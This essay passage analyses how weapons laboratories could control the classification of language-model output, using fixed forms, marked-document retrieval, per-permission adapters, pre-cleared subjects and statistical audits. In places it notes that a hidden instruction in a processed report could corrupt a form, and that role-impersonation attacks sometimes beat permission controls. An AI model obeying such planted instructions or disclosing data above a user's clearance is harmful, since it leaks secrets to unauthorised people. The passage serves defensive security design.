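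The laboratory would have to set the questions in advance as well as the answers. A user who can type their own prompts could ask the model to enter the number of panels in the drying-time field. The form would then show "14" under "days", and the officer's determination would be wrong. A sentence hidden in an inspection report could have the same effect, because models sometimes follow instructions in the documents they process.

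Drybrush's programmers can show from its code that the drying-time field always holds a drying time, but the software around a language model can guarantee only that a field contains a whole number, not what the number means. A strict officer might therefore conclude that nobody can verify such a program "to produce consistent output", as the Department of Energy requires. Short lists of words are safer than numbers because it is harder to state an unrelated fact with them.

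The exception allows an officer to determine that output is always classified, but the officer couldn't declare all the model's prose Secret RD to avoid reviewing it. Many answers would contain nothing classified, and marking a document too high counts as misclassification.

Fixed forms deprive engineers of the explanations and summaries they probably wanted from a language model. The forms would suit repetitive work, such as sorting old reports by subject or recording whether a simulation finished normally. Even then, a combination of entries can reveal classified information. For example, if the model tags reports with keywords from an approved list, the tags "Heron" and "Marlin Gray" on the same report could disclose the classified association between them.

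### Answers from marked documents

With retrieval, software finds relevant documents in a library and adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that this makes access much easier to control, since a laboratory can withhold a document from a user but can't easily remove it from a model's weights.

*Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI* (Ham, 2026) describes how Terrier, the chatbot for the Los Alamos weapons archive, assigns each document to need-to-know groups when the document enters the library, and gives users links to the documents behind an answer. An earlier search project for the archive had a similar requirement to enforce both classification and need to know, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Titan on the Red (advanced AI / ML system)*.

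If every paragraph in the library had its own marking, the software could also show the source paragraph's marking beside each sentence of the answer and mark the whole answer at least as high as the highest of them. Part 1045 lets a classifier rely on a portion-marked source document, although for RD the order also requires the Classification Officer to authorize it. A derivative classifier would still have to make the decision, so retrieval would shorten each review but not reduce the number of reviews.

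Software that retrieved a complete unclassified appendix for internal use could avoid a review altogether, because the order exempts such extracts. But a system that returned only whole appendices would be a search engine and would hardly need a language model.

The order is less restrictive for National Security Information. A classifier may use a source document to classify such information even outside their own subject areas, provided the source is portion marked and its declassification date has not passed. In the earlier example of the delivery to the north shed, the Heron classifier needed a colleague to review the sentence about the guard. If the software had taken that sentence from a portion-marked security plan, the Heron classifier could arguably have classified it alone.

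Few weapons reports are likely to have the necessary markings, since documents containing RD aren't required to have them. Marking the archive would take about 440 person-years if Terrier's two million documents averaged 20 paragraphs each and a classifier took one minute per paragraph. A laboratory could start with the documents that its software retrieves most often.

Old markings can also be wrong. A classifier may have marked a paragraph Secret in 1975 under a guide that the department has since replaced. The software would carry over that marking, which would be too high if the information is now unclassified and too low if newer guidance is stricter. Part 1045 does not allow anyone to lower the level of RD on the basis of a source document.

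The more serious failure occurs when unclassified sources together reveal a classified association. If the software linked Marlin Gray to Heron by combining two unclassified documents, the answer would be Confidential RD even though every sentence was marked "Unclassified". The markings might make a user trust the answer more.

The model may also add facts that are in none of the documents. Ham lists "preventing hallucinations", or false statements generated by a model, among Terrier's challenges. If a laboratory has trained the model on classified reports, the additions may be true and secret. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained on internal data can leak it to unauthorized users, and that adding retrieval increases the risk. Carried-over markings are therefore most reliable when the model has never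 been trained on weapons data.

### Separate models for separate subjects

A laboratory could train one model on paint reports and another on security plans, and give engineers access only to the models relevant to their work. Laboratories already divide their documents this way. In Order 452.7 (2010), for example, the U.S. Department of Energy put sensitive information about preventing the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons into two access categories, Sigma 14 and Sigma 15. Training a separate model for each category would divide generated text in the same way.

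If the laboratory used a separate model for each field, it would still have to review the answers that people keep or send, because separating the models would not make the answers unclassified. But each answer would fall under fewer classification guides, so one classifier could more often review it alone. Separation would also keep an uninformed user from receiving secrets in another field.

Most researchers use adapters because training a complete model for every subject would be expensive. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train on one group of documents, leaving the original model unchanged. Software then switches on only the adapters that a user has permission to use.

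In an early test, *AdapterSwap* (2024) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For the Mistral model, perplexity on documents from a restricted group was 1.9 with the adapter trained on that group and 28.2 without it. This suggests that most of what the model had learned about those documents was in the adapter.

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, tested three ways of organizing adapters on five public datasets. They prove that with one adapter per group of documents, an answer never depends on an adapter trained on data the user isn't allowed to see. The proof assumes that the surrounding system identifies users correctly and that users can't change their own permissions.

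Users who have permission for several groups are harder to serve. When Jayaraman and colleagues switched on several adapters at once and averaged their effects, performance collapsed beyond two groups. Merging the adapters into one worked better, but quality still fell as the number of groups rose. Training a new adapter on each combination of groups gave the best answers. With ten groups, however, there are up to 1,023 combinations, and each new report may require retraining hundreds of adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues expect a real organization to need far fewer combinations.

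*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a system that uses a secret key to select adapters. A request with a valid key goes to an adapter that can reveal private data, and any other request goes to one that conceals it. The system chose the correct adapter every time in the paper's tests. However, someone who steals a key has full access until the organization replaces the key, and the system does not address misuse by authorized insiders. That exclusion matters for classification because most mistakes at a weapons laboratory would come from authorized users with no bad intentions.

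Another approach keeps one model and adjusts the numbers it calculates while producing an answer, pushing them towards the patterns typical of the user's permission level. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the rate of permission violations on three models to between 0.5% and 0.9%, from between 2.5% and 4.7% with no permission rules. Answers took 10% to 25% longer. The measure counts restricted terms in the output, so it could miss paraphrases. When users pretended to have a more privileged role, about one attempt in eleven still succeeded.

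*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for medical records already in the prompt. The table shows how often two models disclosed information above the user's permission level.

| Control | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Permission rules written in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| The PERMIT method | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Written rules alone are inadequate. Llama's disclosure rate was zero, but it rose to 1.0% when users tried to trick the model. With the control, about 85% of the details in its answers matched the reference answers, compared with 92% without it. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend the method as an addition to ordinary access control.

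For weapons data, separate adapters look like the better choice, because a model can't disclose a report if neither its original weights nor its active adapters were trained on it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's restricted knowledge is too entangled with its general abilities to be cleanly separated after training. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici warn in *DOMBA* that training on access-restricted data could expose it to unauthorized users. All these tests used small models and public or invented data, so a laboratory would have to repeat them on its own models and data.

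Separation prevents any model from answering a question that spans two subjects, such as how a paint affects a sensor, unless the user has permission for both. Answering such questions is one of the main reasons to train a model on a whole archive. Ahmadi and colleagues, however, warn that a model that combines too much information may need such a high classification that it becomes useless for its original purpose. They recommend starting with separate systems that have fewer users.

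### Pre-cleared subjects

Los Alamos National Laboratory exempts some subjects from classification review. Its *Designated Unclassified Subject Areas (DUSAs)* (1995) explains the program, which the laboratory's 2018 handbook for classifiers still mentions. The Department of Energy approves a precise definition of a subject that raises no classification concern, such as human genome research or geothermal energy. An employee who knows the subject can then write about it, even for publication, without review by a derivative classifier.

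Each definition has exclusions, and the author must certify that none applies. There must be "absolutely no question" about it. An author who gets this wrong may lose the right to use the program and may receive a security infraction. The approval covers only one laboratory, so an author at Los Alamos can't use a subject the department has approved for Livermore.

A laboratory could apply the same idea to generated text. An engineer who asked a model about ocean currents could read the answer, certify that it stayed within the approved subject and send it without a review. The 1995 guide already exempted purely administrative text, such as a payroll notice. Sinkula gives a similar exemption for administrative emails.

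The program would be of little use for a model trained on the Heron files. Its general exclusions cover anything related to nuclear explosives and any information "derived from a classified program or activity", whether or not the text mentions the connection. On a plain reading, the second exclusion might cover every answer from such a model, including one about ocean currents, because the classified reports affected the model's weights. To use the program for such answers, the department would have to write a new exemption or interpret the exclusion more narrowly.

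The easier solution is to give staff a second model, trained without classified data, for routine questions. Engineers could use the exemption for genome research or accelerator design, and the laboratory would keep the Heron model for questions that need it. This would fail if users found the Heron model better and used it for routine questions too.

Self-certification also depends on the author's knowledge. The 1995 guide assumes that the person certifying a document wrote it and understands the subject and its exclusions. Someone who asks a model about an unfamiliar subject may not notice that the last sentence of the answer falls outside that subject.

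### Sample audits

A laboratory that lets some answers through without review can check a random sample of them afterwards. Part 1045 already requires audits of human decisions. Under section 1045.45 in the eCFR text, the official who manages each agency's RD program must ensure that someone periodically reviews a sample of classification decisions to check that an authorized person made each one, that it was accurate and that the markings are right. The section sets no sample size. It doesn't strictly cover unreviewed answers, because no classifier has made a decision about them, so the laboratory would be extending the rule.

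A clean sample puts an upper limit on the error rate. If a share *p* of all outputs contain an error, the probability that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If 3,000 random outputs contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error in more than 95% of such samples. But a rate of 0.1% means about 100 errors in the 100,000 outputs generated each day in the example. The table gives other results, again at ten minutes per output and six hours of review a day.

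| Outputs checked | Errors found | Upper bound | Errors possible in 100,000 outputs | Working days for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 1,000 | 8 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 100 | 83 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 160 | 83 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 260 | 83 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 10 | 833 |

To be confident that the error rate is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs without finding a mistake. Lowering that limit by a factor of ten would require checking ten times as many.

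The bound also assumes that the auditors notice every error in the sample. If they catch only half, the true error rate could be as high as 0.2% after a clean sample of 3,000. The bound applies only to the period and kind of use sampled, so the laboratory would need a new sample after it retrained the model or opened it to another project.

Audits measure the error rate but do little to prevent errors. If reviewers check 3,000 of a day's 100,000 answers, each answer has a 3% chance of being checked. They would probably miss an answer that revealed an important design secret, and if they did find it, someone might already have published it. Audits therefore make more sense for text that stays among cleared colleagues. A laboratory could also sample answers about Heron more heavily than answers about geothermal energy, as long as it calculated a separate error rate for each group.

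### Combining the arrangements

Review at export is the natural starting point because it fits the existing rules best and works with any kind of model. A laboratory could add retrieval and separate adapters so that users receive only what they have a need to know and classifiers can see where each sentence came from. It could also use fixed forms for routine jobs and a second model without classified data for pre-cleared subjects.

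Suppose users keep or send 5,000 of the 100,000 daily answers, and 1,500 of those are fixed forms, administrative text or answers on pre-cleared subjects. If links to source documents cut the average review from ten minutes to six, the other 3,500 would take about 58 reviewers. Auditing 3,000 of the exempt answers each month would take another four. These inputs are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the combination could need about 62 reviewers, fewer than half of the 139 that export review alone would need.

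The combination is much less effective against associations spread over several answers. The table applies each arrangement to the earlier example, in which a user's questions on Monday and Tuesday produce two unclassified answers that together link Marlin Gray to Heron.

| Arrangement | What happens to the two answers |
|---|---|
| Review at export | They are protected inside the system, but may pass review if the user sends them out separately |
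| Fixed forms | The officer can check combinations on one page, but not across pages |
| Marked documents | Both answers carry the marking "Unclassified" |
| Separate models | The user gets both facts if they are in the same subject, or if the user has permission for both subjects |
| Pre-cleared subjects | Neither answer qualifies, because both concern Heron, but a user could mistakenly certify them |
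| Sample audits | A 3% sample includes both answers about once in 1,100 cases, and the auditor must still connect them |

Auditors would do better to sample whole conversations, or everything one project sent out in a month, but they would have to read far more text for each item.

A classifier could check more directly at the export point. When reviewing Tuesday's answer, the classifier could search everything the laboratory has already released about Heron and find Monday's. The laboratory could keep the released answers without exceeding the 180-day limit, since a classifier has already reviewed them. The search would make each review slower, and it would miss anything the user had remembered and passed on in conversation.
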